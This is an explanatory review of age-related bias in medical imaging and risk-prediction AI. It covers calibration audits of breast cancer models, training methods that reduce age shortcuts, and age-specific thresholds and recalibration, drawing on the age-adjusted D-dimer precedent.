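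*Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026) tested MIRAI, a model that predicts breast cancer risk from a mammogram, on 12,308 US women, 250 of whom developed the disease within five years. The O/E ratio was 0.96, meaning the total number of cancers was close to the number MIRAI predicted. But MIRAI overestimated risk in the half of women at lowest risk, so it must have underestimated risk in some of the others.

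For invasive cancer alone, the ratio of observed to expected cases was 0.68. Much of that gap comes from what the study counted. The ratio of 0.96 for all 250 cancers means the model expected about 260, and dividing the 176 invasive cancers by 260 gives 0.68. Before attributing a low ratio in older women to age bias, an auditor should check that the predictions and the observed cases refer to the same disease.

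In *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, Jiang, Bennett and Colditz (2025) tested a model that also uses a woman's earlier mammograms. Among 206,929 women in British Columbia, its AUROC was 0.76 in those aged 50 or under and 0.80 in older women. When the women were divided into tenths by predicted risk, predicted and observed risks agreed in every group. But each group combined women of all ages, so overestimates at some ages could have cancelled out underestimates at others.

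HealthManagement's *dl risk scores flag interval cancers in breast screening* reports that MIRAI ranked British women by risk about equally well in every age group. DenseBreast-info's *New Paper* reports that a Swedish ten-year model also ranked women consistently across ages. epocrates describes a mammogram score, tested in more than 226,000 women, with strong calibration in every racial and ethnic group. The same calibration check would work for age bands.

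Of these five evaluations and a sixth, of a commercial product called Allix5, three report ranking performance by age, and only the Allix5 evaluation reports calibration by age. Six evaluations are too few to estimate how common such reporting is.

Allix5, from the US company Clairity, predicts five-year breast cancer risk from a mammogram. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorised it on condition that makers of such software report calibration for relevant demographic groups. The agency's decision summary (copy hosted by Innolitics) covers 77,511 exams at five US sites. Clairity used a modified calibration test in which a *p*-value below 0.025 counts as evidence of good calibration, so a small group can't pass just because it has too little data.

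| Group | Exams | *p*-value | Calibration demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 77,511 | below 0.0001 | Yes |
| White women | 34,743 | 0.0016 | Yes |
| Black women | 28,931 | 0.0107 | Yes |
| Under 50 | 20,156 | 0.0498 | No |
| 65 and over | 22,045 | 0.5202 | No |
| Women with breast implants | 1,738 | 0.1153 | No |

A "No" result means the study didn't demonstrate good calibration, which is weaker than showing calibration was poor. But a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the result for women aged 65 and over, who had nearly 13 times as many exams as women with implants, yet a much higher *p*-value.

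According to the product's label, scores above 5% may significantly overestimate risk, particularly those above 10%. Breast cancer becomes more common with age, so older women probably get more of these high scores, and the overestimation may affect mostly them. The *p*-values can't confirm this, because they don't show the direction or size of an error. An O/E ratio for women aged 65 and over would show both.

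## Can training remove the bias?

Developers can reduce age bias by changing how they train a model, but they rarely eliminate it. They can give some patients more weight than others, remove information about age from the network's features, or penalise scores that rise with age. In the most direct comparison so far, on two collections of chest radiographs, the best method cut the change in error rates per decade of age by about a third for one finding and by more than half for the other. For the first finding, most other methods lost their benefit when the test patients were older than the training patients. A model that has similar error rates across ages at one hospital may also not have them at another.

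### Balancing the training data

Evening out the ages in a collection doesn't break the link between age and disease. The earlier shortcut example had equal numbers of 50- and 70-year-olds, but the network still learned to use age because most of the diseased people were 70. The developer has to balance age and diagnosis together, for example by multiplying each person's penalty in training by a weight:

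weight = (share of people that age × share with that diagnosis) ÷ share with both

| Group | People | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, aged 70 | 80 | 0.625 | 50 |
| Diseased, aged 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Healthy, aged 70 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Healthy, aged 50 | 80 | 0.625 | 50 |

In the weighted data, age no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. Dropping patients until the ages match has the same effect but leaves less data, and it removed the shortcut in the chest models of Brown and colleagues. With weighting, 20 healthy 70-year-olds count as 50, so the network may learn quirks of those particular people. As with any balanced collection, the developer also has to correct the predicted risks for the real prevalence at each age.

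Balancing the ages in the training data can't make a disease easier to see in older patients. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on three mixes of ages. In one mix, 35% of the images came from people aged 50 or under and 5% from people over 80. Another reversed those shares, and the third had equal numbers in five age bands. With every mix, the AUROC was highest in the youngest band and lowest in the oldest. The team suspects that wrinkles and pigment changes hide the signs of cancer in older skin. The mix weighted toward older people had only half as many images as the one weighted toward younger people, so its results may understate how much adding older patients helps.

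In breast MRI, networks outline tumours less accurately in younger patients, and balancing the training data helped only a little. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained networks to outline tumours and measured the overlap with experts' outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of patients in each age group, the average overlap was 0.040 lower in patients aged 40 or under than in the oldest group. Giving each group the same number of easy and hard cases narrowed the gap only to 0.036. Training on outlines drawn by software widened it to 0.066, because the software's outlines were worse for younger patients. Developers of risk scores often use software to label their images too, and a network could learn age-related labelling errors in the same way.

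*Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six ways of training on chest radiographs. Balanced sampling only slightly reduced the typical gap in AUROC between the best and worst age groups, from 0.052 to 0.049. Because this result and the skin study both rely on AUROC, neither can show whether balancing evens out false positives at a shared threshold.

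### Learning more from the patients a model gets wrong

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) concentrates training on whichever group the model currently handles worst. The developer sorts patients into groups, such as ten-year age bands. Training then gives more weight to groups with a high average penalty for prediction errors, so the model can't gain accuracy on 50-year-olds by getting worse on 80-year-olds.

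GroupDRO's effect depends on how the developer defines the groups. In the shortcut example, the average penalty is the same at 50 and at 70, because the network makes as many mistakes on diseased 50-year-olds as on healthy 70-year-olds. With groups based on age alone, GroupDRO would have no difference to correct. It would need four groups, one for each combination of age and diagnosis.

Another method, just train twice (JTT), needs no record of age. The developer trains a first model briefly, lists the images it gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those images count several times. In the shortcut example, about two-thirds of the first model's mistakes would be on images of healthy 70-year-olds and diseased 50-year-olds, although these groups make up a fifth of the collection. Giving them more weight weakens the link between age and diagnosis. But the list also includes images with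 wrong labels and images that nobody could read, and these get more weight too.

### Hiding age from the disease classifier

Adversarial training tries to remove age from the features altogether. Brown and colleagues used it in their shortcut test, when they gave the age predictor attached to their network a negative strength. The predictor trains to be as accurate as it can, and the rest of the network trains to make it fail while still predicting the disease:

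loss = disease penalty − λ × age-prediction penalty

The loss is the total that training minimizes, and λ sets how strongly the network hides age. Brown's team trained models at many values of λ, so the shortcut test also produces a set of models for a developer to choose from.

Training a network to hide age may also blur good signs of disease, because a sign of disease can be a clue to age. Suppose a feature in the shortcut example marked the disease perfectly. Someone who saw it could guess a person's age correctly 80% of the time, since most diseased people in that collection are 70 and most healthy ones are 50. The age predictor would use the feature, so training would push the network to blur it.

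Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, train the age predictor only on healthy people so that the network doesn't have to discard disease markers that correlate with age. Because none of these people have the disease, a perfect disease marker can't help predict their ages, and the network can keep it. Age detrending fits its trend line to healthy controls for much the same reason.

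The team tested the method on brain MRI scans of 122 people with HIV, who averaged 51 years old, and 223 healthy people, who averaged 45. The ordinary network relied heavily on areas near the ventricles, which widen with age. The team could also predict healthy people's ages from its features, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real age. Adversarial training reduced that correlation to 0.12. The team then compared the two networks on 122 patients and 122 healthy people of similar ages.

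| | Sensitivity, younger half | FPR, younger half | Sensitivity, older half | FPR, older half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36% | 17% | 66% | 15% |
| Adversarial, age predictor trained on healthy people | 63% | 25% | 76% | 12% |

The FPRs are calculated from the paper's sensitivities and balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Most of the gain came from detecting disease in more young patients, but false alarms among healthy young people also rose. Accuracy improved in the older half too, but that difference could be due to chance. The ordinary network had no excess of false positives in older people to begin with, so the result is better evidence that training can reduce missed disease in the young than that it can reduce false alarms in the old.

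In a second experiment, training the predictor on everyone made the network less accurate. The network had to tell boys from girls on brain scans, and the confounder was each child's stage of puberty. On 200 boys and 200 girls at similar stages, the ordinary network had a balanced accuracy of 87.3%. Hiding puberty with a predictor trained on all the children lowered this to 83.3%, while training the predictor on boys alone raised it to 88.5%. Training it on girls alone made the network less accurate than the ordinary one, and nothing about the problem made boys the obvious choice in advance.

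In the skin study by Raumanns and colleagues, adversarial training gave no clear gain at any age, and its results varied the most between runs.

### Keeping age, but separately

Removing age can discard information a doctor would want the model to use. In the earlier example with 2% prevalence at 60 and 10% at 80, a score that ignored age served both groups worse by the clinic's weighting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, argue that when a characteristic contributes to a disease, a model should rely on it only as much as its true effect warrants. The true effect of age is hard to measure, because the link between age and diagnosis in a dataset reflects both real risk and how researchers chose the patients.

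*FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024) removes age, sex and race from the image features, then adds the recorded values back. It trains one network to recognise those characteristics, then trains a disease network with a penalty whenever its features overlap with the first network's. The patient's recorded age, sex and race then rescale the cleaned features before the model calculates a score. Because the model is given the patient's age, it has less need to infer it from image cues that may not hold elsewhere.

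On the CheXpert radiographs, with patients split at age 60, FairREAD had an average AUROC of 0.839 across four findings, compared with 0.819 for an ordinary network. The largest difference in error rates between any two patient groups was 0.129 for FairREAD and 0.168 for the ordinary network. The eight groups covered every combination of age, sex and race, so these figures don't isolate the effect of age. The researchers had also removed some of the data so that disease rates differed more between groups. This makes a patient's demographic details more useful for prediction and may explain some of the gain in AUROC.

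Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability*, split the features of each scan into three parts. One is for the disease, one for age, sex and hospital, and one for the remaining differences between people. Their loss has three terms:

loss = disease penalty + 1.0 × matching error + 0.6 × reconstruction error

The matching error is small when two people of similar age have similar features in the age part. The reconstruction error measures how well a small network can rebuild the input from all three parts, and reducing it helps the model retain information. On brain scans from ADNI, the model separated people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people with 85.7% accuracy. The best competing method reached 84.5%, and results varied by about 3.5 points between test groups.

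No term in this loss prevents the disease part from also encoding age. The separation depends on training each part for a different task. Zhang's team found that real ages correlated strongly only with the age part, which is encouraging. But the paper reports accuracy and AUROC without false positive rates by age, so it doesn't show that the model flags fewer healthy older people.

### Flattening the trend with age

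*Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, a 2026 paper by Kurian and colleagues at Adelaide University, leaves most age information in the network and removes only a steady trend. The team starts by training an ordinary network for one pass through the data and working out how hard each image is for it. The difficulty *g* is the distance between the score *s* and the correct answer:

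*g* = *s* for a healthy patient

*g* = 1 − *s* for a diseased patient

Older healthy patients were harder for the network to classify than younger ones, and older diseased patients were easier, so scores rise with age in both groups. The correlation between age and average difficulty was above 0.9 in absolute value in each, though difficulty varies much more between individual patients than these averages suggest.

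After the first pass, the method works like this:

1. Rescale ages so that the youngest patient is 0 and the oldest is 1.
2. Fit a straight line of difficulty against age to the whole training set, separately for healthy and diseased patients.
3. Give each image a weight *w*. Images near the line get a weight of 1, and images far from it get less, so that mislabelled or unusual cases don't distort the result. These weights stay fixed.
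4. Continue training in batches of 64 images. In each batch, calculate the slope *β* of difficulty against age for the healthy patients (*β*₀) and for the diseased patients (*β*₁), using the weights.
5. Add both slopes, squared, to the ordinary penalty.

The slope is the usual weighted one, where *z* is the rescaled age and the bars mark weighted averages within the batch:

*β* = Σ *w*(*z* − *z̄*)(*g* − *ḡ*) ÷ Σ *w*(*z* − *z̄*)²

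The full loss is

loss = ordinary penalty + *λ* × (*C*₀ × *β*₀² + *C*₁ × *β*₁²)

with *λ* set to 1.2. *C*₀ and *C*₁ measure how widely ages vary among the healthy and diseased patients in the batch. Each is the variance of the rescaled ages divided by 0.25, the largest variance possible. If a batch happens to contain only people in their 60s, *C* is near 0 and the slope, which would be unreliable, hardly counts.

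Suppose the average score of healthy patients in a batch rises from 0.2 at the youngest age to 0.5 at the oldest, with ages spread evenly. The slope *β*₀ is 0.3 and *C*₀ is about 0.33, so the healthy patients add 1.2 × 0.33 × 0.09, or about 0.036, to the loss. Halving the slope would cut that to a quarter. Because the penalty uses a straight line, the network can still give scores that rise and then fall with age.

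Kurian and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and four alternatives on detecting enlarged hearts (MIMIC-CXR) and fluid around the lungs (CheXpert). They also repeated the tests with mostly younger patients in the training data and mostly older patients in the test data. The table shows how much the odds of a flag change per decade of age, calculated from the separation coefficient. Each average covers three levels of age shift: the two shown and one between them.

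| Training method | Heart, no shift | Heart, strong shift | Heart, average | Fluid, no shift | Fluid, strong shift | Fluid, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 17.9% |
| Even ages in every batch | 30.9% | 38.0% | 35.0% | 12.3% | 15.6% | 13.5% |
| GroupDRO by age band | 21.3% | 35.9% | 28.6% | 12.5% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| JTT | 24.2% | 30.3% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
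| Adversarial | 21.7% | 32.2% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 14.1% |
| Slope penalty | 17.7% | 23.5% | 20.8% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% |

The slope penalty had the best result in every column. It lowered the AUROC by only 0.003 for enlarged hearts and 0.002 for fluid, while JTT lowered it by 0.028 and 0.036. Adversarial training removed a third of the trend for enlarged hearts when training and test ages matched, but almost none of it under the strong shift. Under that shift, balancing the ages in every batch left a worse trend for enlarged hearts than ordinary training did.

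The slope penalty left much of the age bias. With no age shift, the odds of a false positive for an enlarged heart rose 43% per decade of age with the ordinary network and 27% with the slope penalty. If the false positive rate were 10% at age 50, it would reach about 25% at age 80 with the ordinary network and 19% with the penalty. Among patients who did have an enlarged heart, the penalty cut the rise per decade in the odds of being flagged from 26% to 9%, so it evened out sensitivity across ages more than it evened out the false positive rate.

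The comparison also favours the slope penalty somewhat, because the separation coefficient measures a steady trend with age, which is nearly what the penalty shrinks. The evidence covers two findings, one in each of two US collections, and one type of network, DenseNet-121. The age shifts came from resampling within each collection, so the test patients came from the same source as the training patients.

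### When a smaller gap isn't an improvement

A gap can shrink because the model gets worse for everyone. The comparison of six training methods on chest radiographs included mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. Mixup halved the typical gap in AUROC between age groups, from 0.052 to 0.026, but the lowest AUROC for any age group fell from 0.731 to 0.609. Another method, which edits images to hide patients' characteristics, had a gap of only 0.019, but its lowest AUROC was 0.490, about the same as guessing.

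Calibration may suffer as well. For a healthy patient, difficulty is just the score, so a perfectly flat slope would mean that healthy people have the same average score at every age. A flat slope among diseased patients would mean the same for them. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an imperfect model can't achieve both and stay calibrated when prevalence differs with age, as it did for enlarged hearts. Part of the trend that the slope penalty removed therefore probably reflected real differences in risk. Kurian's team reports error rates and AUROC but not calibration, so the paper doesn't show how large that part was.

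Yang and colleagues found this conflict in practice. Among their models for identifying chest radiographs with "no finding", those with smaller age gaps in error rates had larger age gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.85. A developer who uses any of these methods should check O/E ratios in each age band before and after training.

### Does the improvement hold at another hospital?

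Yang's team trained 3,456 networks on radiographs from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five alternatives, and tested them there and on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They focused on how often the networks missed disease. In Boston, the rate at which ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close that gap while keeping AUROC similar.

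The team tested whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps at other hospitals, using 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic. The correlation was negative for five combinations and weak for three more. But for fluid around the lungs and age it was 0.98, so a correction for age can sometimes carry over to other hospitals.

The gap at a new hospital depends on how the move affects each group:

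new gap = old gap + change in one group's error rate − change in the other's

One model for "no finding" had almost the same false positive rate in women and men at the hospital where it was trained. At another hospital the rate rose by 3.9 points in women and 0.8 in men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. No correction at the first hospital could have prevented this, because the gap came from the second hospital's patients or images.

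Developers seldom have data from every hospital that will use their model, so the team also tested ways of choosing a model using only the Boston data. Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about patients worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap, over 42 combinations of collection, finding and characteristic. Adversarial training gave the smallest gaps at new hospitals on average. These results are compatible with Brown's finding that how much a model encodes age is a poor measure of how much it uses age, if a model that holds no age information can't misuse it anywhere, while a model that holds a lot may or may not.

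Kurian's results are less favorable to adversarial training, but they come from a different test, with older patients from the same collection and only one characteristic. Trafton's MIT News article, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes the adversarial models that Yang's team tested as only slightly fairer on new patients than those trained to protect the worst-served group.

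Later methods have narrowed gaps at new hospitals but have not closed them. Gao and colleagues trained FairREAD on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. They again measured the largest difference in error rates between any two of their eight groups.

| Finding | Model | Gap on CheXpert | Gap on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.176 | 0.471 |
| Enlarged heart | FairREAD | 0.113 | 0.378 |
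| Fluid around the lungs | Ordinary | 0.079 | 0.304 |
| Fluid around the lungs | FairREAD | 0.077 | 0.166 |

FairREAD still led at the new hospital, but its gaps there were about twice as large as the ordinary network's gaps at the original hospital. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because the largest difference among eight groups tends to be big when some groups are small. The models also used thresholds set for each group on CheXpert, which may not have suited the new patients.

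*CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds synthetic images to the training data. It adapts an image generator to radiographs, then uses it to create images of new patients or edit images of real ones. The generator can make a patient look older without changing the disease, or add a disease without otherwise changing the patient. Training on the resulting pairs teaches the classifier not to change its answer when only age changes. Compared with adding synthetic images that vary only the disease, this cut the AUROC gap between ten-year age bands by 22% on CheXpert, the dataset used for training, and by 36% on MIMIC-CXR. The reported reductions imply a remaining gap of about 0.07 on both. On skin images, the age gap fell by only 8.5%.

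The approach relies on the generator changing a patient's apparent age without changing the signs of disease, which is hardest where ageing and disease look alike. If it widens a healthy patient's heart to make them look 80, the classifier trains on an image labelled healthy that may look diseased. That could teach it to tolerate normal ageing, or to miss hearts enlarged by disease. An AUROC gap also can't show whether the method lowered the false positive rate in older patients.

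Haoran Zhang, a lead author on Yang's study, told Trafton that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients, and train on their own data when they have enough of it. A hospital that has bought a finished product can test it but can't retrain it.

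## Can age-specific thresholds or recalibration fix a score without retraining?

A hospital can often repair a score for older patients without changing the model, provided the model still ranks those patients well. An age-specific threshold changes which patients the clinic flags but not their scores. Recalibration changes the risk the doctor sees, and it changes whether a patient is flagged only when the corrected risk crosses the threshold. The strongest evidence that an age adjustment can be safe comes from a blood test for clots, because the most relevant imaging studies mostly covered children or hospital inpatients.

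### Raising the threshold with age

In the worked example where ageing only shifts a measurement *x*, a shared cut-off of 1 flags 16% of healthy 60-year-olds and 50% of healthy 80-year-olds. Raising the cut-off to 2 at age 80 brings the FPR back to 16% and lowers sensitivity from 98% to 84%. The cut-off for the ages in between is

cut-off = 1 + 0.05 × (age − 60)

A clinic that uses this formula flags the same people as one that detrends *x* for age and keeps the cut-off at 1.

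If 100 of every 1,000 80-year-olds have the disease, the higher cut-off reduces false alarms from 450 to 143 and cases found from 98 to 84. The clinic avoids about 23 false alarms for each extra case it misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) notes that when one group has higher sensitivity but lower specificity than another, it is unclear which group is worse off until someone weighs the harms of missed cases against those of false alarms.

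### Correcting the stated risk

In the earlier calibration example, a model gave older patients a 12% risk when only 6% of them had the disease, and the calibration intercept was −0.76. The hospital recalibrates the model by adding that intercept to the log odds of every older patient's risk, which multiplies the odds by 0.47. A risk of 12% then becomes 6%, 30% becomes 17% and 90% becomes 81%. Halving every risk would also turn 12% into 6%, but it would turn 90% into 45%, even though a modest error in the starting odds should matter little when a scan plainly shows the disease.

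At a decision threshold of 10%, the clinic no longer flags patients whose risk was corrected from 12% to 6%. It could flag the same people by leaving the risks uncorrected and raising the threshold for older patients to 19%, since an uncorrected 19% means a real risk of 10%. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that the best threshold on a miscalibrated score is where its calibration curve crosses the target risk.

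Age-specific thresholds and recalibration can be interchangeable when a score is used only to flag patients, but they differ when someone reads the score itself. A woman deciding about a biopsy needs to know that her risk is 6%, and a higher threshold would leave 12% on her report.

Recalibration also does not close a gap in FPR that comes from real differences in risk, as in the calibrated model described earlier. Only separate risk thresholds would close it, and they would make decisions worse at one age or both.

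### Refitting with age as a term

Most hospitals will want one correction that covers all ages. They can fit this equation to their own past patients:

log odds of disease = *a* + *b* × *L* + *c* × *A* + *d* × *L* × *A*

Here *L* is the log odds of the model's predicted risk and *A* is the number of decades after age 60. The calibration intercept *a* and slope *b* work as before, *c* adds a shift for each decade of age, and *d* lets the slope change with age.

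If everyone in the calibration example were either 50 or 70, the fit would give *a* = −0.02 and *c* = −0.74, with *b* at 1 and *d* at 0. The correction would hardly change a 60-year-old's risk. It would lower an 80-year-old's log odds by 1.5, which cuts the odds to less than a quarter, although the data contain no 80-year-olds. A hospital shouldn't apply the correction outside the age range used for the fit. With enough patients, it can replace the straight line with a smooth curve, and it should check the result on patients it didn't use for the fit.

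A correction for age alone can leave errors in smaller groups, such as risks that are too high for older women and too low for older men. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, describe perfect calibration across several demographic groups as an ongoing area of research. One approach, called multicalibration, works through overlapping groups in a loop:

1. Choose the groups, such as women over 70, inpatients over 70 and everyone with a pacemaker. A patient can belong to several.
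2. Within each group, compare the average predicted risk with the observed risk among patients who have similar scores.
3. Where the gap exceeds a set tolerance, move those patients' scores by the size of the gap.
4. Repeat, because correcting one group may unsettle another, until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

The correction loop has to end because each correction lowers the average squared error by the gap squared times the share of patients it covers, and the error can't fall below zero. The loop is less reliable for small groups. Among 40 patients with a real risk of 10%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 5 percentage points, and the loop would adjust the scores as if that difference were a real error.

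### When neither repair is enough

Neither age-specific thresholds nor recalibration changes the order of patients within an age group, so neither helps when the model ranks older patients badly. Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers who want to remove a race gap to examine thresholds before retraining. That advice is weaker for age, because many of their chest classifiers also ranked patients less accurately in some age groups than in others.

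A hospital may also have too few older patients with the disease to recalibrate the score reliably for them. With only 10 cases in an age group, the corrected odds could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.9, so the hospital would do better to apply only part of the correction.

Thresholds are also unreliable when they are set using few cancers. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) describes a threshold placed at the lowest score of any cancer in the test set, which would have cleared 43.8% of exams and avoided 31.7% of unnecessary recalls without missing a cancer in that set. But the next cancer has a 1 in (*n* + 1) chance of scoring below the lowest of *n* earlier ones. That chance is about 1% with 100 cancers and 9% with 10, and some hospitals will have only 10 cancers among women over 80.

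A fix can also go out of date, so a hospital that sets a threshold for its older patients has to set it again after replacing its scanner. Schurz and colleagues set thresholds for three mammography AI systems on images from one manufacturer's machines and applied them to images from another's. Thresholds from GE machines raised the false-positive rate on Philips images by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Thresholds from Philips machines lowered the false-positive rate on GE images, but the systems then found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a single threshold flagged 5.0% of exams from Philips machines and 23.5% from Siemens machines.

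### Tests of separate thresholds in imaging

The most direct tests of age-specific thresholds applied tools built for adults to children. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports on a commercial tool that scores radiographs from 0 to 100, with a recommended adult threshold of 15. The best threshold for children was 44.5, which raised specificity to 92.4% and lowered sensitivity slightly, to 80.0%. The researchers chose this threshold to maximise the sum of the two on the same children, so it would probably perform a little worse on a new group.

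*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* summarises a study by Shin that also started from an adult threshold of 15%. In this study, the best thresholds for children were lower rather than higher, at 11% for a collapsed lung, 14% for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and 6% for fluid around the lungs. Even with the lower threshold, sensitivity for a collapsed lung in children aged two or under rose only from 0.5 to 0.6. A hospital can't assume which way a threshold should move for an age group, or that moving it will be enough.

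In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) set separate thresholds for adult inpatients and outpatients at a Munich hospital. They lowered each threshold until a further one-point gain in sensitivity would have raised the share of flagged radiographs by more than one point. They tested the thresholds on 200 radiographs from each group and counted flags in a year of routine images.

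| Finding and group | Threshold, default → new | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged in routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, outpatients | 0.145 → 0.009 | 47% → 87% | 98% → 69% | 11% → 44% |
| Fluid around the lungs, inpatients | 0.145 → 0.033 | 76% → 94% | 89% → 66% | 41% → 59% |
| Lung nodules, inpatients | 0.089 → 0.186 | 91% → 91% | 68% → 82% | 39% → 22% |

For nodules, the higher threshold removed many false alarms with no visible drawback, but only about 11 of the 200 inpatients had a nodule. For fluid, the gain in sensitivity came with four times as many flags among outpatients, which a busy department might reject.

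Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, combined a change in training with new thresholds to detect rare findings on chest radiographs. They gave rare findings in small patient groups more weight in training, then chose thresholds suited to rare findings. On one collection, the share of rare findings missed in the worst-served age group fell from 82% to 13%. On a second collection, the share missed across all patients fell only from 87% to 74%. Lower thresholds always catch more disease but also raise more false alarms, so these figures need to be weighed against the false alarms.

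For older adults, the nearest evidence comes from Schurz and colleagues, who tuned thresholds on one age group and applied them to everyone. Besides changing the FPR, as described earlier, thresholds tuned on women aged 70 to 74 lowered cancer detection by 2% to 9%, and those tuned on women in their 40s raised it by 19% to 36%. A threshold that suits one end of the age range doesn't suit the other, but the team didn't test a separate threshold for each age group. Lotfinia and colleagues also leave open whether separate thresholds would remove the gaps without harming any group.

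### A precedent from blood tests

D-dimer is a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down a blood clot. A low level makes a clot unlikely and spares the patient a scan. But D-dimer also rises with age in people without clots, so the usual cut-off of 500 µg/L could rule out a clot in the lungs for 60% of patients under 40 but only 5% of those over 80.

Righini, Van Es and colleagues (2014), in *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*, tested replacing the fixed D-dimer cut-off of 500 with one that rises with age. From age 50, the cut-off is the patient's age times 10, or 780 for a 78-year-old. The trial covered 3,346 patients with a suspected lung clot at 19 hospitals in four European countries. Doctors first judged from symptoms and history how likely a clot was, and sent the likeliest cases straight to a CT scan. Of the other 2,898 patients, 337 had a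 D-dimer between 500 and their own cut-off, and would have had a scan under the old rule. The doctors left them unscanned and untreated, and followed them for three months.

One of the 331 patients in the final analysis (0.3%, confidence interval 0.1% to 1.7%) had a clot during follow-up. The team had decided beforehand that the upper end of the interval must not exceed 3%. The rate was 0.5% among patients with higher readings or a high initial suspicion of a clot whom further tests had cleared. Among the 673 patients aged 75 or over, the number whom the blood test could clear rose from 43 to 200.

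*Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Deep Vein Thrombosis* (2026) repeated the test of an age-adjusted cut-off, this time for clots in the legs, in 3,205 patients. Of the 161 patients who tested negative only under the age-adjusted cut-off, none had a clot within three months (upper confidence limit 2.3%). Among the 379 patients aged 75 or over, the new cut-off raised the number of negative tests from 33 to 99.

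The age-adjusted cut-off doesn't make error rates equal across age groups. *Raising the D-dimer bar* (Fatah, Catella and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of 13 groups of patients, totalling 12,497 people. In those over 80, the FPR fell from 85% with the fixed cut-off to 65% with the age-adjusted one, while sensitivity stayed above 97%. In those under 50, the FPR was 33%. The doctors aimed to spare as many older patients a scan as they safely could, which still left the FPR well above that of younger patients.

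The D-dimer precedent also shows that an age-specific cut-off that works for one test may not work for another. More than 30 commercial D-dimer tests exist, and Fatah and colleagues cite an 86-year-old with a lung clot whose readings on five of them ranged from 590 to 1,170. With a cut-off of 860, some of those tests would have missed the clot. An AI score may vary at least as much between products, software versions and scanners. The clot trials withheld further tests from patients who fell below an age-specific cut-off and then checked what happened to them, which none of the imaging studies above did.

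### Weighing benefit and harm

Net benefit is a way to compare thresholds by the good they do:

net benefit = (diseases found − *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) × false alarms) ÷ number of patients

Here *t* is the risk at which a further test is just worth having. At a *t* of 10%, finding one case of disease is worth nine false alarms. The table applies this to the worked example, with a prevalence of 2% at age 60 and 10% at age 80, as in the earlier section on calibrated models.

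| Per 1,000 people | Cut-off on *x* | Diseases found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60, shared cut-off | 1.00 | 17 | 156 | −0.5 |
| Age 60, best cut-off | 1.85 | 11 | 32 | 7.7 |
| Age 80, shared cut-off | 1.00 | 98 | 450 | 47.7 |
| Age 80, best cut-off | 2.00 | 84 | 143 | 68.3 |

At 60, the shared cut-off is slightly worse than testing nobody, which has a net benefit of 0. The best cut-offs for the two ages are only 0.15 apart, because ageing from 60 to 80 raises the best cut-off by 1 and the higher prevalence lowers it by 0.85. Cut-offs of 1 at age 60 and 2 at age 80 would equalise the false positive rate but give a lower net benefit.

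Both of the best cut-offs correspond to a real risk of 10%. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues show more generally that one risk threshold is best for all groups if the score is calibrated in every group and a hit or an error has the same consequences in each. In their experiments on heart-disease risk, training methods designed to even out performance between groups typically brought no group more net benefit than ordinary training with a well-chosen threshold.

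The consequences are often different for older patients. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a false alarm can lead to more imaging, months of surveillance and biopsies that seldom find anything. These are likely to be harder on a frail patient. Screening also causes overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers too slow to cause symptoms in the patient's lifetime, which is one reason to use a different threshold in old age. Estimates of the share of screen-detected breast cancers that are overdiagnosed range from about 10% to over 50%. An overdiagnosed cancer is still a cancer on biopsy, so it counts as a success in sensitivity and net benefit unless someone lowers the value of finding it.

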